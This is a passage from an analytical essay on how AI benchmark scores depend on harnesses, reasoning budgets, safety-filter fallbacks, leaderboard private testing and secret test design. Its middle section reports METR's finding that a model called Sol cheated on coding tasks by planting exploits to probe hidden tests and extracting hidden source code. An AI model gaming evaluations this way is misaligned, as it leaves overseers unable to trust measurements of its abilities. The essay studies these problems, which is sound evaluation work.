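Every adapter run scored higher and cost less than every Standard run. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and, by ARC Prize's timing, ran about 3.7 times as fast.

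In the Standard results, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With reasoning off, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, where it can keep what it needs, while at low effort it may think briefly in private and then lose the result.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable score because it was measured through the same interface that every provider's models use. It also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score measures how well Astra does with the memory features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize decided to report both scores from then on.

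OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Sol and Claude scores came from the official harness, but a footnote says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own. TNW repeated the comparison with Sol in its launch coverage and later corrected it to 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

That is still a gain of about 55 points with the harness held fixed, and switching Astra to the adapter adds another 37. But how much of the 92-point difference between the two scores in OpenAI's table is attributed to the harness may depend on whether the model or the harness is switched first. If Sol would have scored 30% on the same games with the adapter, switching the harness first would attribute only 22 points to the harness and 70 to the model. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs both models' scores in both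 harnesses.

The leading models have since nearly reached the test's ceiling. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, with no harness specified. The GPT-6 family's 99.95% matches Astra's adapter score, while GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the official harness of July, so anyone who compares the two is likely to repeat the mistake that TNW corrected.

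### Harnesses that help solve the test

A harness can do much more than preserve a model's memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and plans its moves inside the program. With the same weights, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games in Schema, 38.3% in OpenAI's harness and 13.3% in the official one. Zeng and colleagues reported the Schema score themselves, and ARC Prize hasn't verified it. Some of the gain came from rerunning, at a higher reasoning effort, the games on which Sol had scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

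ARC Prize wants to exclude harnesses in which human designers have done part of the learning. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness builders had evidently supplied knowledge of the first game that the model couldn't acquire on its own.

Tools are a less clear case, because the model may control how they are used. ARC Prize also ran Astra in an outside group's harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Nobody had given it these programs, so they are evidence of its ability, but a model without code execution could not have shown the same ability. ARC Prize describes the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance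 of the model and its tools. Its usual tests give models no extra tools, and it rules out web search in particular because searches could leak the unpublished games.

### Equal tokens, money, time or computation

The harness also limits how much a model can reason before each answer. To compare models fairly by giving them all the same reasoning budget, the evaluator has to choose a unit for that budget, and the choice can determine which model scores highest.

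Suppose Model A is large and runs on fast hardware, while Model B is small, cheap and slow. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 100 billion | 25 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $8 |
| Tokens per second | 250 | 50 |

The evaluator lets A use 20,000 tokens on each question, and A scores 68%. Each question costs $0.40, takes 80 seconds and requires about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, since a model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. She then gives B the same budget in each of the four units.

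| What the evaluator holds equal | Tokens B can use | A's score | B's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20,000 | 68% | 60% | A |
| Money | 50,000 | 68% | 71% | B |
| Time | 4,000 | 68% | 40% | A |
| Computation | 80,000 | 68% | 75% | B |

All of these results are correct. A company that pays by the token cares about money, a trader who needs an answer within a minute cares about time, and someone studying which developer has the more efficient model cares about computation.

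An outsider can measure some of these units better than others:

- **Tokens.** She can count the tokens in visible replies, but she has to trust the provider's count of hidden reasoning. Even an accurate count doesn't give a common unit, because tokenizers cut text differently and a token takes more computation in a larger model.
- **Money.** She can measure this precisely, because the provider sends a bill. ARC Prize calculates cost from public retail prices. But a price includes the provider's profit or subsidy, so a developer can improve its model's score per dollar by cutting the price.
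- **Time.** She can measure this with a clock, but it also depends on the provider's hardware and on how many other customers are using it.
- **Computation.** She can't measure this at all if the developer keeps the model's size private. Nor can she see whether the provider runs several attempts in parallel and returns only one.

Providers can also let customers trade one unit for another, such as money for time. OpenAI sells a fast mode for Astra that is up to twice as fast at twice the price. If Model B's developer ran it only in such a mode, $0.40 would buy 25,000 tokens instead of 50,000, and B might well lose the comparison on money even though the model hadn't changed.

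Comparing Astra with Sol by price per token would make Astra look much worse value than comparing them by cost or time per task. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token, but TNW, citing the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that it costs only 75% more per task at maximum effort. This implies that Astra uses about 30% fewer tokens per task, if the mix of input and output is similar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, while Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

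ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions, which an outsider can count exactly. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But people still cost less. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332. The benchmark had 135 games at launch and 25 are public, so if its size hasn't changed, that run covered at most 110 games and cost at least $157 per game.

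Reasoning levels such as "high" aren't a common budget either, because each developer defines its own. Sometimes the setting doesn't reach the model. Epoch found that one host of the open model gpt-oss wasn't receiving the correct level from the service that forwarded requests to it, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

A fixed limit also affects models differently depending on how long they normally reason. Epoch found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond, and some hosts don't allow that many. A model that is cut off before it answers is marked as failing, even if it was close to the solution. The evaluator learns more by testing each model at several budgets and publishing the scores with their costs, as ARC Prize did for Astra. If one model scores higher at its smallest budget than another at its largest, the unit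 used to measure the budget doesn't affect the ranking. If their score ranges overlap, the evaluator should say which unit she used and why it suits the decision.

### When the model exploits the test

METR's June 2026 evaluation of Sol shows that an evaluator can control the harness and still not get a stable result. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

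METR (2026) detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how it scores these attempts.

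| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures probably underestimates Sol, because it may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for finding bugs in METR's software. Leaving them out fits Harding and Sharadin's view that an output is evidence of an ability only if the model was "trying" to do the task. But it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

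The choice also affects comparisons between developers. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while either of the other estimates would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

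OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its harness. METR doesn't mention receiving the training environments, the automatically graded practice tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning. These might have helped explain the cheating. If some of them had let Sol earn rewards by finding hidden tests, METR would have had good reason to think Sol learned to cheat there. It could then have checked its own tasks for similar weaknesses and rewritten them. METR believes the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so rewriting the tasks might have produced more honest attempts.

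But the training environments couldn't have shown how many of METR's long tasks Sol could solve honestly. METR would still have needed to run Sol on versions of the tasks that it attempted without cheating. The environments also couldn't have settled how to score an exploit. A customer who wants working software should count it as a failure, while someone assessing the danger to poorly secured computer systems should count it as evidence of a real ability.

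Knowing the training environments would be more decisive for judging whether a model had practised for a test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common mechanics but worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this fits training on data from the same genre, but his test can't identify the data. Anthropic's list of training environments could largely settle whether Opus 5 had practised for ARC-AGI-3.

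### One harness for all or the best for each

Epoch AI recommends using a common harness to compare models, and using leading products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to find out how much the best systems can do. The first approach corresponds to the identical conditions, and the second to the equally favourable conditions, that Harding and Sharadin's critics and supporters argue about.

The best argument for a common harness is that ranking models by their best results also reflects how well each harness was built. One team may have spent months tuning its harness to the test while another spent a day. If the harness contains knowledge of the games, as it did when Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another, the score doesn't measure the model's ability to learn them. A common harness also gives outsiders one published program to inspect and rerun.

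Supporters of using each model's best harness can reply that no common harness is neutral. A harness that discards reasoning puts a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning, but has little effect on a model that writes everything down. Supporters can also cite ARC Prize's policy of aiming to put people and AI systems through the same procedure, since people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. By Firestone's standard of matching constraints, the adapter arguably allows a fairer comparison between Astra and a person. A regulator who relied on the official harness would also have greatly underestimated how well Sol learned unfamiliar games in the products people were already using.

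For safety decisions, the second argument is stronger, since anyone trying to misuse a model can change the harness. For rankings, Chollet's rule is a sensible compromise, because it allows general features that any customer can use and excludes knowledge of the test. Those features still differ between developers, so the ranking describes the model together with its developer's memory system. Running both harnesses shows how much that matters, but it is expensive. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, yet every Astra run in its table cost more, and few independent evaluators could afford twelve of them.

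The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 59 benchmarks into a single scale for 264 models, goes further towards using each model's best result. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different reasoning levels or hosts, Epoch AI keeps only the highest, because it wants to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Few models have been tested on all of the benchmarks. Before combining the scores, Epoch rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero and, where it knows that some of a benchmark's questions are faulty, the highest achievable score counts as one. It combines results only for models with the same name and release date, and leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores.

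Taking the highest score removes many of the errors caused by bad hosts and low reasoning levels. For example, it would keep GLM-4.6's score of around 80% on GPQA-Diamond and discard its scores below 40%. But it also favours models that evaluators have tested more often. Suppose two models would both average 70% on a test, with a standard error of 2 points for each run. If one is run once and the other is run six times independently, their expected highest scores are 70% and about 72.5%. The highest scores may also come from different settings on different benchmarks. A model's position on the index may therefore reflect a combination of settings that no customer would use for all their work, at a cost the index doesn't report.

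## Which model was tested, and which scores were published

An evaluator usually tests a service, although rankings list the score under a model's name. Between the request and the reply, the provider may add instructions, block the question, send it to a different model or run a compressed copy of the weights. The developer may also have tested several versions and published only the best result.

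### Between the request and the answer

These are the main things that can change a score even if the evaluator uses the same questions and the same harness:

| What intervenes | Effect on the score | What an outsider can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that the provider adds to the prompt | Up or down, by changing the length, style or caution of answers | Sometimes part of the text, if the model repeats it |
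| A filter that blocks a request before the model receives it | Down, if a blocked question counts as wrong | That a request failed, but not what the model would have answered |
| A refusal by the model itself | Down, for the same reason | The refusal, but often not whether the model or a filter produced it |
| Routing or fallback to another model | Towards the other model's score | The switch, if the provider reports it |
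| Compressed weights | Usually down, often slightly | With open weights, a difference from the original, which she can run herself |
| An unannounced update | Up or down | A change large enough to show up when she repeats the test |

Hosts can save memory and money by compressing a model. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding the weights to four bits cuts their memory use to about a quarter. The rounding introduces small errors throughout the network. Hosts don't always disclose the compression, but some listings on the public ranking site Arena show it. For example, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* gives one of Nvidia's models the suffix NVFP4, which is a four-bit format.

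Open-weight models give the best evidence of how serving affects scores, because every host starts from the same weights. GLM-4.6's GPQA-Diamond scores differ widely between hosts, and differences in training can't explain the gap. Refused requests and shortened replies contributed to it, so it doesn't measure the effect of compression. Arena had been running two Cosmos3 image models through the hosting company fal.ai, but in August 2026 it replaced their scores with scores from the models' native service. Outsiders can rarely check how serving affects a closed model, because they have no original copy to compare with the service.

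An evaluator can check for unannounced updates by asking a model the same questions every month. If the model gets 80% of 200 questions right, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is 4 points, so she would probably miss a 5-point drop. With 2,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.3 points and she would probably notice the drop, but she still wouldn't know whether the provider had changed the weights, the filters or the hidden instructions.

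Votes that accumulate over months have the same weakness. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four rankings, using only votes cast since the start of that month. Arena gave no reason, but Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn the model after its release in June, and people who voted before and after the break may have been rating different services.

### Scores that combine several models

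Fable 5 also provides the clearest measurements of how filters affect a score. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Through the API, customers received a refusal unless they had enabled a fallback to Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, recorded the switch in a separate log, so evaluators who read only the answers could have missed it.

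The testing company Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both ways:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Flagged questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The filters barely affected the overall index, but on graduate-level science questions they made a difference of 37.6 points, between 55.56% and 93.18%. Opus 4.8 must therefore have supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score. Neither score measures Fable 5's own ability in science. Without the filters, it would presumably have scored at least 55.56%, but the results don't show how much higher.

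Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those on which Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the first group, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. The pass rate on the second group was 17.6%. The 22.8% figure measures a single model, but it covers only the tasks that the filters let through, so if Fable 5 were strongest in biology, the figure would not show it.

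Filters also affect some tests much more than others. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its release, recorded fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index and 9% of those in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% of those in GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Anthropic reported fallback in under 5% of sessions on average. A customer working on spreadsheets will therefore encounter the fallback less often than the rates on science tests would imply, while a biologist may encounter it constantly.

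The same mechanism explains a label on the company's current ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives the entry's full name as "Adaptive Reasoning, Max Effort, Default Fallback" and its score as 58. "Max" is the highest reasoning setting. "With fallback" means that another model handles any request that Anthropic's safeguards stop Opus 5.5 from handling, and the result still counts towards Opus 5.5's score. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5.5, Opus 4.8 finished the flagged cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Opus 5 finished the flagged tasks on biology and the development of advanced language models. If Artificial Analysis used the same defaults, up to three models contributed to the 58.

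How much this matters depends on the share of flagged tasks, f, and on how well each model does on them. If Opus 5.5 would average a on those tasks and the substitutes average b, the published score is f(a − b) lower than Opus 5.5's own. Suppose f is 8%, as it was for Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 would beat the substitutes by 20 points. The listing would understate Opus 5.5 by 1.6 points. If the evaluator instead counted the flagged tasks as failures, and the substitutes had averaged 58 on them, the score would fall by 4.6 points, to about 53.

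Opus 5.5 led the October ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026) with a score of 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (57) and GPT-6.1 Sol (55). With these invented but plausible numbers, changing only the treatment of flagged tasks could move Opus 5.5 from first place to behind both OpenAI models.

A model's label doesn't reliably show when this has happened. The October ranking lists the model as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)" and doesn't mention fallback. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) likewise ranks "Claude Opus 5 (max)", although Opus 4.8 was available as a fallback during the test. Anthropic's own results for Opus 5.5 include some tests run with fallback and some without. The software company Zapier ran one of them, AutomationBench, without fallback models, so every intervention by the safeguards counted as a failure. Anthropic notes that this lowered the score.

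I think the fairest practice is to publish both scores, as Vals AI did, ideally with the share of flagged questions. Customers can then see how well the service performs and how much of that performance comes from the model they are paying for. Neither score measures the model's ability without its filters, which is what regulators most need to know, and only the developer can provide access to the unfiltered model.

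### The best of many private tests

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the Chatbot Arena ranking (now called Arena) in a version that differed from the one Meta released. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the ranking and promised to change their rules.

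Visitors to Arena type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each player's strength from wins and losses and takes account of the opponents' strength. On Arena's scale, a model that leads another by D points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes. This advantage is small, but many models have similar scores, so it can move a model up several places in the ranking.

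Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. From about 5,800 contests collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before releasing Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the image ranking, for a total of 43. Google had ten private variants on the main ranking, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the site and ran four private variants for the study.

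By testing many variants, a developer may find one that voters really do prefer, which is an improvement if the developer then releases it. Testing more variants also gives the developer more chances of a lucky high score. Suppose that N variants are equally good and that each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The best score's error is below zσ only if all N errors are, which has probability Φ(z)<sup>N</sup>, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single error is below zσ. For ten variants, this probability is about one half at z = 1.5. With a standard error of 10 points, the best score is therefore at least 15 points too high about half the time, and its average error is also about 15 points.

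| Equally good variants tested | Average error of the best score, if σ = 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

Singh and colleagues estimated the advantage by simulation, but their figures conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. By the formula above, the first figure would require a spread of about 65 points in the variants' measured scores, and the second a spread of about 27.

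They also ran a small experiment on the site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the variance in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to its actual scores. It estimated that a developer gains about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades as new votes come in. It also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. Arena is right that the simulation can't establish the size of the effect. But the overlap doesn't answer the main criticism, because a developer that may publish the higher of two indistinguishable scores benefits from the random difference between them.

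New votes reduce the error. If a model enters the ranking with 2,000 votes and a score 15 points too high, 2,000 new votes will roughly halve the error, and 18,000 will reduce it to about 1.5 points. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the error at once. But a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days, when the score is least reliable.

Private testing also gives developers data, an advantage that new votes don't remove. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters, though the increase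 is what one would expect from training on the test task.

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that gives the site early access to a model to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it has been retested. A score based on votes from before the release is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several variants privately, and Arena still sends them the results and conversation data. Singh and colleagues had asked for a published limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time, and for permanent publication of every score, but Arena has adopted neither.

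Developers could also adapt a model to the voters with a system prompt, the hidden standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose this prompt. The later version doesn't include that permission.

### Developers' own scores and independent ones

Developers' published scores closely matched independent ones in a study by Epoch AI, which is somewhat surprising because developers have an incentive to choose flattering conditions. Epoch took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared its published score on GPQA Diamond with the score Epoch measured. It then divided each difference by the standard error of its own result and looked for differences too large to be due to chance.

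| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences between Epoch's scores and the published ones was statistically significant. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the other seven developers reported a higher score than Epoch found. Across all seven, the reported scores were 1.1 points higher on average, with a standard error of about 1 point, so the average difference could easily be due to chance.

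The study is good evidence against gross exaggeration on this test, but it probably could not have detected an inflation of 2 or 3 points in any one score. The test is also multiple-choice, and the prompt and harness have little effect on its results. Agreement is harder to achieve on long programming tasks, but it does happen. For example, Anthropic measured Claude Opus 5 at 52.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command-line environment, and the public ranking listed it at 51.8%.

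A developer can report accurate scores and still make a misleading comparison if it changes the test procedure between announcements. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500 problems and dropped the tool. It averaged Claude Opus 4.5's results over five attempts and Claude Opus 4.6's over 25. OpenAI used a subset of 477 problems from o3-mini onwards.

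Averaging over more attempts makes a score more precise without systematically raising it, so that change is harmless. Leaving out problems can matter more. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set of 500, depending on how it did on the other 23.

Majority voting affects a score more than averaging does, although both use repeated attempts. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, averaging many attempts gives it 0.6 of a point for that question, while a majority vote among 64 attempts gives it the full point about 93% of the time. OpenAI used votes among 64 answers for o1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and among eight for o3. Comparing one model's voted score with a rival's average would favor the first model, because the rival could have improved its score by voting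 too.

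## Comparing models without seeing inside them

A buyer might reply that most of these hidden conditions don't matter to her and that developers don't need to disclose anything. She wants to know how well a system will do her work, and she can find out by giving it some of that work and marking the results. If she keeps the questions secret until the test, no developer can have trained on them.

### The case for testing outputs alone

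Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort customers' letters. It draws 500 letters at random from last month's post, has experienced staff sort them, and runs the same letters through two commercial models, A and B. Model A sorts 80% correctly. The standard error is 1.8 points, so A's success rate on letters like these is probably within about 3.5 points of 80%. This calculation assumes nothing about A's training data or architecture. If A does well because its developer trained it on thousands of insurance letters, that training will help with next month's letters too.

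People accept this reasoning in other fields. Doctors relied on general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they work, because experience showed that they were effective. A test result is also harder to fake than a disclosure. A developer can leave an embarrassing dataset out of its documentation, but it can't easily make a model sort letters if the model lacks that ability.

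The argument works as long as the letters stay much the same and the provider doesn't change the service. But regulators usually have to judge a model that millions of people will use for purposes nobody has listed, so they can't draw a random sample of its future work. Whether a score carries over to new tasks then depends on why the model succeeded.

In 2023, researchers showcased a unicorn that GPT-4 had drawn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams out of typed commands. The drawing is impressive if GPT-4 worked out how to build a unicorn from simple shapes, but less so if the training data contained many TikZ animals. Programmers had collected such drawings in an online forum. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) uses this example to argue that telling these explanations apart depends on inspecting the training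 data. That is slightly too strong, because an outsider could ask for 20 unusual objects and see how many the model can draw. But the outsider would have to guess which objects were unlike anything in the training data.

Secret tests also reveal little about rare failures. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes in n trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 mistakes in a million uses. So a company with a steady supply of similar work can reasonably rely on outputs alone, but a regulator can't. A regulator who gets no disclosure still has to test outputs, and some ways of testing them are better than others.

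### Secret questions and public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so. They want evaluators to keep the content secret and publish the design. Secrecy protects against results like GPT-4's on Codeforces, a programming competition site, where it solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones. Publishing the design lets outsiders check that a test of "general intelligence" isn't mostly a test of programming.

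The College Board, which runs the SAT for American university applicants, keeps its live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does something similar in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them all on data that the companies never see. It publishes the protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias, but often keeps the data secret even after the test.

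Testing students or the algorithms NIST evaluates is easier than testing a commercial language model. Students forget most of the questions they see, while a developer can record every question that reaches its servers. NIST has the algorithms on its own machines, so its data never has to leave, but evaluators have to send their questions to AI developers because the developers keep the models.

Truong and colleagues also use economic theory to argue for secrecy. In one model they discuss, an employer tells a worker that it will randomly choose between two ways of weighting several performance measures. The worker can't concentrate on whichever measure is easiest to improve, so he has to spread his effort. This can work better than any fully open scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about his own strengths. An AI developer that didn't know whether mathematics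 or programming would count for more would have a similar reason to improve both.

The proposal is unclear, however, about whether scoring rules should be secret. Truong and colleagues count them as content, which should be secret, but they also list scoring criteria among the things evaluators must publish to earn trust. A reasonable compromise is to publish how the evaluator marks each answer and hide the scoring weights until after the test.

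Keeping test questions secret guards against contamination, both exact and reworded, for as long as they stay secret. Evaluators have to keep replacing the questions, because each test of a closed model exposes them. Secrecy doesn't stop developers from training on the same type of task, and publishing the test's design may even encourage it. A developer that reads that a test consists of multi-step tax problems can write 100,000 of its own, much as SAT tutors drill their students on the published question types.

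### Who has access to the test

A secret test is fair only if it is equally secret from every developer. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024, when the best models solved about 2% of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was withholding some problems from OpenAI to check the results independently.

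Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but access to the problems could have helped even if OpenAI complied. A developer that can see a test can try several versions of its model, prompt and harness on it and announce the best result. It can also see which branches of mathematics come up most. Rivals without the problems could do neither, and an outsider comparing the two scores could not work out how much the access had helped.

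Held-back problems help, but with a small set an evaluator can detect only large advantages from access to the other problems. Suppose a developer can see 250 problems, the evaluator holds back another 50, and the model's true success rate is 25% on both sets. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 6.7 points, so the model would have to score roughly 13 points higher on the visible problems before the evaluator could be fairly confident that access had helped.

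Scale AI holds the private tests behind its SEAL leaderboards and also sells training data to the developers whose models it ranks. It excludes models that may have been exposed to the questions in an earlier test, but Truong and colleagues point out that the tests may share task patterns with the data Scale sells. Training on that data could then prepare customers' models for the tests without anyone leaking a question. Anyone using a private test to compare developers should therefore ask who paid for it, who has seen the questions and answers, and what else the test's owner sells to the companies it ranks.

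### When both sides have something to hide

Developers want to protect their models, and evaluators want to protect their tests. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. Let P<sub>D</sub> be the information that the developer wants to keep private, and R<sub>E</sub> the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. Let P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>D</sub> be the same sets with the roles reversed. The problem is mutual when

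P<sub>D</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>D</sub> ≠ ∅

Training data usually belongs to the first overlap, because developers have commercial and legal reasons to hide it and evaluators need it to interpret their results. The second overlap is less obvious, because a developer doesn't need to read the test questions themselves. It does need to know that the evaluator is keeping within the agreed limits and storing confidential material safely, and the simplest way to check is to watch her work.

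Evaluators also have reasons to hide their methods. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to control emissions properly only during the test. An AI developer could cheat without special software, because it runs the model and usually knows when a test is taking place, so it could serve a different version. Some developers offer not to store customers' requests, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that evaluators can verify this. That is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of an earlier ARC-AGI test and never on the fully private one.

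Letting the developer watch an evaluation could make it more effective. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give evaluators more information about the model. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence.

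#### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An evaluator could use one as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can recover the weights from the code, and the developer can't later find different weights that match it.
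2. The evaluator sends her questions.
3. The developer runs the model. With each answer it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from that question.
4. The evaluator checks the proofs and marks the answers.
5. After release, a customer can ask for the same kind of proof and check it against the same commitment.

This would prevent a developer from switching models, using compressed weights or updating the model without telling anyone, but it wouldn't hide the test from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues examined two proposals of this type and found that both assume the developer can see the whole audit.

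The proofs also take a lot of computation. Haochen Sun and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that rate, a test of 500 questions could take up to 125 hours on one machine, while the model might answer them in an hour or two without proofs. Larger models and longer reasoning require more computation to prove, so proving long agent tasks on a leading model looks impractical for now.

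#### Running the test in a sealed processor

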